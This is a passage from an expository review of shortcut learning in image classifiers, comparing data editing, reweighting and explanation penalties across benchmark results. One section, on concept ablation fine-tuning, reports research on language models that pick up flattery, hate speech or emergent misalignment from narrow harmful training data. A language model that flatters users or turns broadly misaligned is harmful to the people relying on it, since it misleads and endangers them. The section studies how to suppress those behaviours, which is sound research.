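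Large pretrained models didn't remove the problem. Without any training on Waterbirds, the image-text model CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that reasons before answering, reached 70.6% when prompted to ignore the background, but did much worse without that instruction.

Waterbirds gives AutoBackSwap an advantage because Sagawa and colleagues made the dataset by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so AutoBackSwap's composites come from almost the same process as the test images. The other two datasets in the comparison are a better test of the method because image generators produced each picture as a complete scene.

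Spawrious has four dog breeds and six backgrounds. In its "one-to-one" version, 90% of each breed's training images have that breed's own background, and the other 10% have a background common to all breeds. In the "many-to-many" version, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two share another pair, so no image contradicts the link between a pair of breeds and its backgrounds. Spurious Vehicles has the same paired design, with four vehicle types in four settings. The test images have swapped or shifted backgrounds.

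| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Group DRO | DFR | Chang and colleagues' edits | AutoBackSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spawrious one-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 91.9% | 89.6% | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| Spawrious one-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 54.9% | 45.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
| Spawrious one-to-one, hard | 71.7% | 80.1% | 64.5% | 74.9% | 81.4% |
| Spawrious many-to-many, easy | 81.1% | 77.6% | 75.8% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
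| Spawrious many-to-many, medium | 50.7% | 47.3% | 49.8% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Spawrious many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 47.1% | 39.1% | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| Spurious Vehicles | 9.5% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 87.2% |

Group DRO beat ERM in all three one-to-one tests, where the common background partly breaks the link, and lost to it in all four paired tests, as the argument about empty groups predicts. The two methods that edit images did far better than the rest in the paired tests, but AutoBackSwap's lead over Chang and colleagues' edits mostly disappeared. It was ahead in four of the seven tests, often by less than the variation between runs. Its clear advantage on Waterbirds may therefore be partly due to how that dataset was made.

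AutoBackSwap still needs much less annotation. Its detector learned from 400 rough masks on each of these datasets, while Chang and colleagues' method had a mask for every image. On Spurious Vehicles, giving AutoBackSwap full masks raised its worst-group accuracy from 87.2% to 90.1%. (For Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles, the rough masks came from a large segmentation model, to imitate hand labeling.)

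None of these experiments included an explanation penalty. Decoy-MNIST shows that a penalty can work under perfect confounding, but it is a much easier problem than separating a bird from a forest background. Chang and colleagues tested a gradient penalty on Waterbirds, but with 5% of the birds on the opposite background.

### Choosing settings when validation data share the shortcut

Validation data from the same source as the training data contain the same shortcut, so validation accuracy is a poor guide to how strong a penalty should be. The table shows results for the two-feature model with a gradient penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the shortcut.

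| Penalty strength λ | Accuracy on confounded validation data | Accuracy with the shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | almost 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 99.4% | 93.3% |
| 100 | 97.8% | 97.7% |

Validation accuracy is highest with no penalty and falls as the model improves, so a developer who trusted it would turn the penalty off. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) makes the general point that if some setting makes a correction method behave like ERM, ordinary validation accuracy will probably favor that setting. The paper proposes a score, the "Price of Unawareness", for the worst-case drop in performance from choosing a model without group labels.

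Delzer and Bender show how misleading validation accuracy can be in real networks. They trained classifiers on 800 images and validated them on 200, with a shortcut that predicted the correct label 98% of the time in both sets. On tissue images where the hospital was the shortcut, the uncorrected classifier had 99.0% validation accuracy but 9.2% worst-group test accuracy. On synthetic squares where the background brightness was the shortcut, the figures were 97.5% and 1.8%.

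Group labels help little when the groups are tiny. These validation sets had two images in each counterexample group, so a model that is right on half of such images would score 0% on a group a quarter of the time and 100% just as often. Delzer and Bender chose settings by the average accuracy over the four groups, and one of those images can change that average by 12.5 points. Some methods did better with error-prone group labels than with correct ones, which Delzer and Bender attribute to unreliable model selection.

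Many published results avoid this difficulty because the validation data contain plenty of counterexamples. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that Group DRO, group subsampling and several methods that need no group labels in training are all tuned on worst-group validation accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues could generate extra images of the rare groups to evaluate models on Waterbirds, which they note was impossible for their other datasets. Without such data, the ranking of methods can change. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) compared methods on CelebA using average validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, and many of the methods that infer groups did worse than ERM.

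The AutoBackSwap comparison depends on counterexamples in the same way. Roder and Schweighofer tuned every method on Waterbirds with the counterexample groups present, looking at both worst-group and average validation accuracy, then removed those groups and reused the settings. The results therefore show that AutoBackSwap can train without counterexamples, but not that a developer without any would have found the same settings. The reused settings may also have suited some methods better than others.

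A developer without counterexamples can use masks to produce edited validation images in which the shortcut is random or reversed. In the two-feature model, this recovers the last column of the table. The edits should differ from those used in training, or a model could score well by recognizing the fill. For a gradient penalty, the developer can also use Ross and colleagues' rule of matching the size of the penalty to the cross-entropy, which doesn't require validation accuracy. Accepting a small fall in validation accuracy is less reliable, because the developer can't know how large the fall should be. It is about 2 points in the table, but a noisier core feature would make it larger.

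The most reliable option is to collect some real counterexamples, even if there are too few to train on. Testing on 100 images from a missing group measures accuracy on that group with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

### Concept ablation in language models

Fine-tuning a language model can involve perfect confounding too. Suppose every training answer shows both a behavior the developer wants and one the developer doesn't want. The data then don't show which behavior the model should carry over to new questions. The unwanted behavior is not a shortcut in the strict sense, because it isn't a cue in the input. But reweighting fails here too, because no training answer shows the wanted behavior without the unwanted one.

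Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) for this problem in 2025. It leaves the training data unchanged and removes a concept from the model's internal activations while the model trains. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe it as a projection that acts in both the forward and the backward pass. If $h$ is an activation vector and the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted concept, the projection is

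$$h\;\mapsto\;h-VV^{\top}h .$$

Later layers can't read the concept from the projected activations, and no gradient passes back through the removed directions. Someone still has to identify $V$, which plays the same role as the mask in an image.

Projecting out a concept only during training, like masking only the training images, leaves any existing reliance on the concept unchanged. It therefore works only if the original model didn't have the unwanted behavior. The model could also learn to represent the concept in directions outside $V$. Delzer and Bender describe this risk for a related projection method in image classifiers and advise freezing the layers before the projection.

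Riché and colleagues compared CAFT with several other methods in nine setups across five model families. In one setup, the training answers gave harmful advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was meant to learn to answer in French without emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. To measure this, they sampled ten answers to each of 48 questions unrelated to the training task. In other setups, the wanted behaviors included technical vocabulary and writing in capitals, and the unwanted ones included flattery and hate speech.

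Their own method trains a small set of add-on weights to produce the unwanted behavior, using separate data that supply the information missing from the main training set. They attach these weights, frozen, during the main training so that the rest of the model is less likely to learn the behavior, then remove them.

On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off than this method between keeping the wanted behavior and suppressing the unwanted one. It also did worse than two simpler techniques, which prompt or steer the model toward the unwanted behavior during training. In three setups where a prompt couldn't produce the unwanted behavior, CAFT did slightly better than prompting. But in one of these, which used a model without instruction training, only the add-on weights reduced flattery.

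The developers of a competing method ran this comparison, which has wide confidence intervals and large differences between setups. In the misalignment setups, Riché and colleagues reported the best of several variants for prompting and steering, but only one version of CAFT. They note that a developer has to choose a method before the main training and that it is hard to predict which will work best.

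## Shortcuts in color, texture and frequency

A color cast, a texture or a faint pattern of stripes can cover the whole image, including the core feature. A mask marks a region of the image, so it cannot separate such a shortcut from the core feature.

### Why a pixel mask can't isolate color

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, used a version of MNIST in which color predicts the digit in training but is random in testing. A classifier can identify most training digits without using shape, by counting pixels of one color. Their ERM classifier got 99.5% of training images right but only 35.9% of test images. Because the color appears only on the digit's strokes, blanking those pixels would remove the digit, and penalizing their gradients would discourage the network from using shape as well as color.

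The two-feature model shows the problem exactly. Suppose digits are red or green, and let $R$ and $G$ be the red and green values of a pixel, each measured from its average over the training set. The pixel's brightness depends on the digit's shape, so let the core feature be $c=R+G$. The difference between the channels gives the color, so let the shortcut be $s=R-G$. The model is then

$$f=ac+bs=(a+b)R+(a-b)G .$$

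A gradient penalty on both channels of the pixel adds

$$\lambda\big[(a+b)^2+(a-b)^2\big]=2\lambda(a^2+b^2),$$

which penalizes shape and color equally. Under perfect confounding, the solution has $a/b=\lambda/(\lambda+0.125)$, so color keeps the larger weight at every penalty strength.

The developer needs to penalize only the response to a change in color. Raising $R$ by ½ and lowering $G$ by ½ raises $s$ by 1, leaves $c$ unchanged and changes the output by $b$. Penalizing the square of that change adds $\lambda b^2$, the same penalty as if the color had its own pixel.

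| Penalty strength λ | Correct with the color reversed, whole pixel penalized | Correct with the color reversed, color change penalized |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15.9% | 50% |
| 1 | 40.1% | 93.3% |
| 100 | 49.9% | 97.7% |

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, found the same weakness in real networks. They took X-rays of children's hands, grouped by age into five classes, and brightened some training images in one class. The mask for this cue covers the whole image. A VGG-16 network classified 49.8% of brightened test images correctly, and fine-tuning it with the 2017 pixel penalty did not change that figure. Penalizing a direction inside the network, as described below, raised it to 77.7%.

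Converting every image to gray is a simpler fix for color shortcuts, but the usual formula weights green about twice as heavily as red. A pure green digit therefore comes out brighter than a pure red one, and the brightness can still reveal the class. Recoloring each digit at random avoids this. Both methods discard color that belongs to the core feature, which would be a serious loss in images of skin lesions.

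### Penalizing the response to a known change

In the early 1990s, Simard, Victorri and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop*, introduced a penalty for changes that a developer can describe, such as a small rotation. Let $T_\alpha(x)$ be the image $x$ after a change of strength $\alpha$, with $T_0(x)=x$. The tangent vector $t(x)$ is the derivative of $T_\alpha(x)$ with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha=0$, so it gives the rate at which each pixel starts to change. Tangent propagation adds

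$$\mu\,\big(\nabla f(x)\cdot t(x)\big)^2$$

to the loss, where $\mu$ sets the strength. The model may still respond to any of the pixels, as long as its responses cancel when they all change together in this way.

For example, the brightening in the hand X-rays turns a pixel value $v$ into $(1-\alpha)v+255\alpha$, with $\alpha=0.3$, so the tangent vector at that pixel is $255-v$. Dark pixels change most, and white ones don't change at all. Without a convenient formula, a developer can estimate the tangent vector by applying a very small change, subtracting the original image and dividing by the strength of the change. For rotations and shifts of digit images, Simard and colleagues also smoothed the images slightly, because the method only works when pixel values change gradually.

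Training on randomly transformed images adds the same term. Write $g(\alpha)=f(T_\alpha(x))$ for the output after the change, and let $\alpha$ be random with mean zero and small variance $\sigma^2$. With $r=f(x)-y$ as the error on the original image, the expansion used earlier for pixel noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\alpha\big(g(\alpha)-y\big)^2\approx r^2+\sigma^2g'(0)^2+\sigma^2\,r\,g''(0).$$

By the chain rule, $g'(0)=\nabla f\cdot t$, so the middle term is the tangent penalty with $\mu=\sigma^2$. The last term measures curvature along the path of the change. It becomes small near the optimum for the same reason as in the pixel-noise case, and the argument has the same gap.

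Simard and colleagues preferred the penalty because slightly distorted copies are so similar to the originals that a network learns slowly from them. They tested this on a function of one variable that should be flat around three points. Training on distorted copies took 8,000 passes through the data to reach stable performance, while training with the penalty took 1,300, and each pass required less computation. A later chapter, *Tangent distance*, cautions that a network with too little capacity won't benefit from the added constraint. These experiments are old and didn't involve a shortcut, but the algebra applies to any gradual change.

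Slope penalties have the same limits here. If every training digit is pure red or pure green, a network can be insensitive to small shifts around each color and still give opposite answers for the two. Recoloring digits across the whole range corrects this. Tangent propagation therefore suits cues that vary gradually, such as brightness, better than cues with a few distinct values.

### Patterns spread thinly over the image

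An image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients of light to fine stripes. A frequency shortcut is a pattern, or a band of patterns, whose strength predicts the label. For example, a scanner might leave faint stripes in images that come mostly from one hospital. The stripes barely change any single pixel, but a network can add up the small changes.

If the stripes always have the same form $p$, adding them with strength $\alpha$ gives $x+\alpha p$, so the tangent vector is $p$. Penalizing the response to the whole pattern avoids the dilution described earlier for many copies of a shortcut. For example, $p$ might be $+1$ or $-1$ at each pixel of a 32×32 image, with a linear model spreading its response evenly across the pixels. A penalty on pixel gradients, or independent noise in each pixel, is then about a thousand times weaker than a penalty on the response to the whole pattern.

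When the stripes' position varies between images, one tangent vector isn't enough. The developer can penalize the responses to a sine wave and a cosine wave of the same frequency, which together can represent stripes at any position.

Filtering the frequency band out of every image, in training and in use, removes the shortcut completely, but it also removes any core evidence in that band, such as fur or fine hair. Randomizing the strength of the stripes in every training image keeps the rest of the band available, but it requires a way to remove or cancel the existing stripes.

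*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tested such randomization on 8,000 small photographs of cats and dogs. Each photograph had four artificial cues (a corner patch, a color tint, a border and a faint grating), and each cue agreed with the label 95% of the time. An ERM network trained from scratch had 99.2% accuracy on data like the training set but 0% in the worst group. Randomizing all four cues raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. The tint and grating overlap the animal at every pixel, so no mask could have removed them without removing the animal too. But Alavi could change the cues perfectly because they were drawn onto the images, and a developer may not be able to remove a real scanner's pattern from a photograph.

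### Penalizing a direction inside the network

Some cues can't be varied gradually in strength. In a second experiment, Dreyer and colleagues hid a message in the lowest bits of the pixel values in one class of ISIC images. Overwriting the lowest three bits changes a pixel value by at most 7 on a scale of 0 to 255 and provides no smooth transition between the original and altered images. The developer can still collect images with and without the cue and compare the network's internal features on them.

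Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC), the method that Dreyer and colleagues propose, works as follows:

1. Choose a layer of a trained network (they use the last convolutional one) and freeze everything up to that layer.
2. Record the features $h$ at that layer for images with and without the cue, and estimate the direction $v$ in which the cue moves them.
3. Fine-tune the later layers with an added penalty $\lambda\,(\nabla_h f\cdot v)^2$.

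This penalty applies tangent propagation to internal features, using one estimated tangent vector for all images. The layers below the chosen layer must stay frozen because $v$ would no longer describe the cue if they changed. Because the new gradient stops at the chosen layer, the penalty added about 20% to the training time of VGG-16 in Dreyer and colleagues' tests, compared with about 73% for the pixel penalty.

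Training a linear classifier to tell the two sets of images apart and using its weights as $v$ can give the wrong direction. Let $q$ be 1 if the cue is present and 0 otherwise, and suppose two features are $h_1=q+n$ and $h_2=n$, where $n$ is variation unrelated to the cue. The classifier learns $h_1-h_2$, which equals $q$, so its direction is $(1,-1)$. But the cue changes only $h_1$, so the correct direction is $(1,0)$, which the covariance formula from the previous section gives. A model that outputs $h_1+h_2$ incurs no penalty along $(1,-1)$, even though its output rises by 1 when the cue appears.

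Dreyer and colleagues checked this by adding the cue to images and measuring how the features changed. For VGG-16, the covariance estimate had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change, while classifiers and other regression methods were below 0.6. The match was worse for individual images. A black timestamp on a dark background, for instance, hardly changes the features.

RR-ClArC can also penalize a single class's output. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to ImageNet pictures of tench, a fish, and penalized the timestamp direction only for the tench output. This preserved accuracy on classes such as "digital clock", where digits are real evidence. Accuracy on those classes fell with two related methods, which change the features directly and so affect every class.

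### When the direction contains part of the core feature

In the two-feature model, suppose the estimated direction is $(\eta,1)$, so it includes $\eta$ units of the core feature for each unit of the shortcut. The penalty is then $\lambda(\eta a+b)^2$, and a strong penalty forces $b=-\eta a$. If $\eta$ is positive, the model uses the shortcut with the opposite sign to offset its use of the core feature.

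| Core feature in the direction, η | Correct when the shortcut agrees with the label | Correct when the shortcut is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 99.2% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 57.9% | almost 100% |

(The figures assume a very strong penalty and Gaussian noise in the core feature.)

The case in the last row can easily occur. If the shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of images and the developer estimates the direction from all of them, the covariances give $\eta=0.9$. Estimating it from a single class gives $\eta=0$ in this model, but in real data the shortcut may still correlate with relevant features within a class. In ISIC, the patched lesions seem to be easier cases than other benign lesions, so a patch direction estimated from benign images could also capture what easy lesions look like.

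Dreyer and colleagues found that as the penalty weight $\lambda$ increased, accuracy on images with the cue rose up to a point and then fell. Correction can also reduce accuracy on images without the cue. In CelebA, where a visible collar predicts hair that isn't blond, it fell from 96.6% to 92.0% for one network. The researchers attribute such losses to overlap between the cue and useful features.

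### Changing the texture of training images

Networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. To counter this, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized ImageNet in 2018. They used style transfer to repaint each photograph in the style of a painting while keeping its outlines and label.

Sauer and Geiger generate new combinations instead. Their counterfactual generative network has separate parts for an object's shape, its texture and its background, and each part receives its own class label. A fixed formula then combines the outputs,

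$$x=m\odot u+(1-m)\odot w,$$

where $m$ is the shape as a mask, $u$ the texture and $w$ the background. Giving the three parts different labels produces pictures such as a mushroom shape with barrel texture. A classifier then learns to predict the label that one chosen part received, while the other two vary at random.

The researchers measured texture use on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The table also shows how many points of accuracy a network loses when objects appear on random backgrounds instead of backgrounds typical of their class.

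| Training data | Decisions that follow shape | ImageNet accuracy | Loss on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.1% | 7.3 points |
| Stylized ImageNet | 81.4% | 60.2% | 9.4 points |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 7.4 points |
| ImageNet and generated combinations | 54.8% | 74.0% | 3.3 points |

(All rows use ResNet-50. In the last row, the shape figure is for an output trained only on shape, while the ImageNet accuracy is for an average of three outputs.)

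Training only on stylized images made the network rely on shape but lowered its accuracy by 16 points, probably because texture is real evidence for many classes. Keeping the original images in the training set preserved most of the preference for texture, and keeping confounded originals has a similar effect in the two-feature model. Stylizing did not reduce reliance on backgrounds, whereas the generated combinations, which also vary the background, more than halved the loss from that reliance. These scores come from older networks, so they are better evidence about the effects of the training data than about the accuracy of current models.

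On three MNIST variants, Sauer and Geiger added generated combinations to the original images.

| Where the shortcut is | ERM | With ordinary generated images | With generated combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit color | 35.9% | 40.7% | 95.1% |
| Digit and background color | 10.3% | 10.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and background texture | 10.1% | 10.4% | 85.7% |

(The figures are test accuracy with random colors or textures. Guessing gives 10%.)

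The ordinary generated images preserved the link between color and label and helped little, so the benefit came from the new combinations rather than the additional data. The generator can make combinations that never occur in training because it produces shape and texture separately. On MNIST, for example, the texture part cuts its output into pieces and shuffles them, which destroys any outline. The method requires a clear object and background, which Sauer and Geiger say medical images lack.

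### Removing one shortcut when there are several

Suppose two shortcuts both match the label in every training example. With a very small L2 penalty, the linear model gives each shortcut a weight of 0.5 and the core feature a weight of 0. A gradient penalty on one shortcut, however strong, moves its weight to the other, so the model relies twice as much on the second shortcut while the training loss stays at zero.

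Counterexamples prevent this complete transfer, but correcting one shortcut can still increase some errors. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with UrbanCars, a set of composite images labeled by whether the car is an urban or a country type. The shortcuts are the background and an object beside the car, such as a fireplug or a cow. Each shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of training images. The training set has 8,000 images, according to the paper's supplement, so both shortcuts disagree with the label in only about 20.

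| Method | Shortcut labels used | Background reversed | Object reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | none | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

(The figures are points of accuracy lost relative to data like the training set.)

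Using labels for only one shortcut more than doubled the loss from the other. Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble instead edits the images and trains a separate last layer for each type of edit. Another classifier sets how much weight each layer gets for a new image. The method doesn't need shortcut labels for each image, but the developer must know which shortcuts to edit.

Alavi offers an explanation. If the cues are independent within each class, logistic regression adds up their log-odds, so a cue that is right with probability $p$ contributes $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for or against the correct label. Take a core feature that is right 90% of the time (2.20), shortcut A at 95% (2.94) and shortcut B at 85% (1.73). When the core feature is right, the totals are:

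| Shortcuts removed | A reversed | B reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 3.41 | −2.48 |
| B | −0.75 | 5.14 | −0.75 |
| A | 3.93 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Both | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

A positive total means a correct prediction. With both shortcuts present, B helps the core feature outweigh a misleading A. Removing B makes the model fail whenever A is reversed, although its weight on A hasn't changed. The worst total still improves, from −2.48 to −0.75. Removing A, the stronger shortcut, makes predictions correct for every group even though B remains. The UrbanCars results with labels for only one shortcut follow this pattern. The loss with both shortcuts reversed fell, while the loss from the unlabeled shortcut rose.

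Alavi, whose paper is a preprint, used AI tools to develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments. The additive rule is standard, and the tests on images mostly support it. In a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut, randomizing only the background reduced accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomizing both raised it to 98.2%. One prediction failed in the cat-and-dog experiment. Accuracy should have stayed the same in groups whose misleading cues had all been randomized already, but it fell by 8.5 points as more cues were randomized, because the remaining cues had been offsetting the model's mistakes about the animal.

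The evidence that a texture fix strengthens other shortcuts is weaker. In ImageNet, many training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and adding one to test images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. After Li and colleagues retrained its last layer with stylized images, the rise was 36 points. The class has only 50 test images, so the difference is three images. Across all classes, the watermark reduced accuracy by 25.4 points before retraining and 25.9 points after.

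It is still uncertain how shortcuts of different strengths combine in deep networks. *MiMu* (2025) speculates that a weak shortcut may reduce reliance on a strong one, but leaves the question to further work. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that the usual tests confirm only that a model avoids the shortcuts developers already know about.

A test can also miss shortcuts when the same images contain several. When Alavi put eight in the same images, changing one rarely changed the prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. A search that counted changed predictions found no shortcut in three of five runs, while a search that measured the change in the model's score found all eight.

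## What an explanation penalty adds in measured comparisons

A developer who can edit the shortcut out of the training data could have several reasons to add an explanation penalty or use one instead. The penalty might cope better with a shortcut that fills a large region, or need fewer counterexamples than reweighting. It leaves the training images unedited, and the deployed model needs no mask. Adding it to a data change that already works might also improve the results. Experiments provide evidence on each of these, but most leave out the data change that would be the strongest alternative to the penalty.

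Heo and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. On three datasets, they trained small networks from scratch with a gradient penalty, with Group DRO, and with three kinds of perturbation inside the mask: average noise (Avg-Ex), a search for the worst perturbation (PGD-Ex) and guaranteed interval bounds (IBP-Ex). They also added the gradient penalty to PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST, all digits | Decoy-MNIST, worst digit | Plant leaves, worse class | ISIC, worst group |
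|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.1% | 10.5 ± 5.4% | 54.8 ± 1.3% | 55.9 ± 2.3% |
| Group DRO | 64.1% (doubtful) | 28.1% (doubtful) | 58.0 ± 4.6% | 58.5 ± 10.7% |
| Average noise | 29.5% | 19.5 ± 1.4% | 64.5 ± 0.3% | 55.2 ± 6.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% | 46.2 ± 1.1% | 68.2 ± 1.4% | 60.2 ± 7.4% |
| PGD-Ex | 67.6% | 51.4 ± 0.3% | 78.5 ± 0.3% | 64.4 ± 4.3% |
| IBP-Ex | 68.1% | 47.6 ± 2.0% | 73.8 ± 1.7% | 64.2 ± 1.2% |
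| PGD-Ex and penalty | 96.9% | 95.8 ± 0.4% | 76.7 ± 2.8% | 67.5 ± 1.1% |
| IBP-Ex and penalty | 96.9% | 95.0 ± 0.6% | 80.1 ± 0.3% | 65.2 ± 1.8% |

(The figures are means and standard deviations over three runs.)

The paper calls the last three columns worst-group accuracy, but only the ISIC groups combine the label with the shortcut. On Decoy-MNIST and the plant images, the groups are the class labels, so the worst group is the hardest digit or the harder type of leaf. The figures for these two datasets still reflect reliance on the shortcut, because Heo and colleagues changed it in every test image.

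### When the shortcut fills half the image

All the methods did equally well on the original Decoy-MNIST, which has a small gray swatch, so Heo and colleagues built a harder version. Half of each training image shows the digit, and the other half has a color that reveals which digit it is. The sides are chosen at random. In the test images, the color belongs to a different, randomly chosen digit, so a network that used only the color would get every image wrong. ERM came fairly close, with 15.1% accuracy.

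The gradient penalty and PGD-Ex performed about equally well. PGD-Ex was 5 points better on the worst digit, but the penalty was 5 points better on average accuracy across all digits. Average accuracy is the more direct measure because every test image has a misleading color. Using both methods raised it to 96.9%.

This gain holds across a range of settings, so lucky tuning doesn't explain it. In an appendix, Heo and colleagues varied the penalty strength from 5 to 1,000 without PGD-Ex, and accuracy on the worst digit stayed between 21.5% and 36.2%. The 46.2% in the table falls outside this range, possibly because the main experiment also tuned weight decay. PGD-Ex without the penalty scored between 13.6% and 58.6% across seven perturbation sizes. With a perturbation size of 3 and penalty strengths from 0.1 to 5, the combination scored between 87.6% and 95.8%.

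Average noise did much worse than the penalty, although the two are closely related when the noise is small. This may be partly because the penalties tested included much stronger ones. The largest noise tested had a standard deviation of 2, which for squared error corresponds to a penalty strength of at most 4, whereas the penalties went up to 1,000. A developer can keep strengthening a penalty without covering the region in noise.

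The Group DRO figures are probably a copying error, so they are not evidence of how well Group DRO works. The paper reports that Group DRO raised average accuracy from 15.1% to 64.1%, but no training image contradicts the color shortcut, so reweighting has no counterexamples to emphasize. Both Group DRO figures and their standard deviations are also identical to those in the appendix for a gradient penalty of strength 10.

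Heo and colleagues could also choose settings by measuring the failure they wanted to prevent, because their validation images had misleading colors, as the test images did. A developer may not have such validation images.

The most important omission is a method that replaces the whole colored half of an image with one from another training image. The appendix varies only the penalty strength and the perturbation size. With the halves swapped, color would carry no information about the digit, and an ordinary network should do about as well as the combined method. PGD-Ex could in principle have turned the colored half into almost anything, because a perturbation size of 3 covers nearly the whole range of values on the usual scales for MNIST pixels. But its search had only seven steps to find a harmful change, while a swap makes one immediately.

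The evidence therefore supports adding a penalty to worst-case training when the shortcut fills a large region, at least on this synthetic dataset. It doesn't show that a penalty is better than replacing the region.

### Combining a penalty with changed inputs on real photographs

The gains from combining the methods were much smaller on real photographs. One dataset contains images of leaves that are healthy or have a fungal leaf spot. Each leaf lies in a nutrient medium, and ordinary networks use features of that background to classify the leaf. Heo and colleagues masked the background and tested the models on images whose background they had replaced with a constant average color.

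Adding the penalty to IBP-Ex raised accuracy on the harder class from 73.8% to 80.1%, but adding it to PGD-Ex lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 76.7%, which is within the spread. The PGD-Ex result contradicts the paper's statement that the combined methods beat their components on every dataset. Group DRO was unlikely to help if it used the same groups as the evaluation, because the labels "healthy" and "diseased" contain no information about the background.

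The constant test background also favors some methods for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. An ERM network may fail partly because it wasn't trained on such a background, as with other blanked regions. Training on images with the same constant background would have removed this disadvantage, but Heo and colleagues didn't try it.

A second test added noise to the background instead. The table shows accuracy on the harder class.

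| Training | Noise level 1 | Noise level 10 | Noise level 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.5% | 38.1% | 22.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 66.1% | 53.4% | 34.8% |
| PGD-Ex and penalty | 67.2% | 60.6% | 50.8% |

At the lowest noise level, the penalty alone did almost as well as the combination. The gap grew to 16 points at the highest level, as one would expect, since the penalty constrains the model only near the training images. The table has no row for PGD-Ex alone, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed to the combination.

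On ISIC, combining PGD-Ex with the penalty gave the highest worst-group accuracy, 67.5%, compared with 64.4% for PGD-Ex alone. This 3-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the PGD-Ex runs. The per-group accuracies also leave some doubt about what improved.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Mean of the two groups without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
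| ERM | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Group DRO | 72.4% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 68.3% |
| Average noise | 62.3% | 97.8% | 71.0% | 66.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| PGD-Ex | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| PGD-Ex and penalty | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

The gradient penalty raised the network's accuracy on unpatched benign images by 11 points and lowered it on unpatched malignant images by 16 points. This is what should happen if the network stops treating the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer. But a developer could get a similar trade-off from the ERM network by raising its score threshold for calling a lesion malignant. Mean accuracy across the two unpatched groups is less sensitive to the threshold, and on that measure the best method beat ERM by only about 2 points.

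Malignant images with pasted patches would have tested reliance on the patch directly, but Heo and colleagues split the archive at random, so their test set has no such images. They did remove patches from benign images, and on those, adding the penalty to IBP-Ex made no measurable difference (82.5% compared with 81.6%, with standard deviations of 9.5 and 16.5 points).

Their last dataset is a small part of Salient-ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs in which annotators approved maps of the core and spurious regions. Heo and colleagues used about 600 images of six kinds of animal and a network pretrained on ImageNet. They measured relative core sensitivity, which compares accuracy when noise covers everything outside the core region ($A_C$) with accuracy when noise covers everything outside the spurious region ($A_S$). With $\bar A$ as the average of the two, the score is

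$$100\times\frac{A_C-A_S}{2\min(\bar A,\,1-\bar A)}.$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible for that average. If the two accuracies are 90% and 60%, for example, the average is 75%, the largest possible difference is 50 points, and the score is 60.

| Training | Relative core sensitivity | Accuracy | Accuracy with noise in the spurious region |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.9 | 96.4% | 87.5% |
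| Gradient penalty | 52.5 | 88.3% | 82.2% |
| PGD-Ex | 58.7 | 93.8% | 90.2% |
| PGD-Ex and penalty | 65.0 | 94.6% | 93.8% |

The penalty alone improved the sensitivity score but made the network less accurate than ERM, even with noise in the spurious region. Adding it to PGD-Ex raised accuracy under noise by 3.6 points, or about five more correct predictions on roughly 150 test images. The paper gives no Group DRO or average-noise results for this dataset.

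The large gain on Decoy-MNIST doesn't carry over to every network either. Heo and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on the same images and penalized its attention maps. Adding the penalty to PGD-Ex changed accuracy on the worst digit only from 37.4% to 39.4%, with standard deviations of about 3 points.

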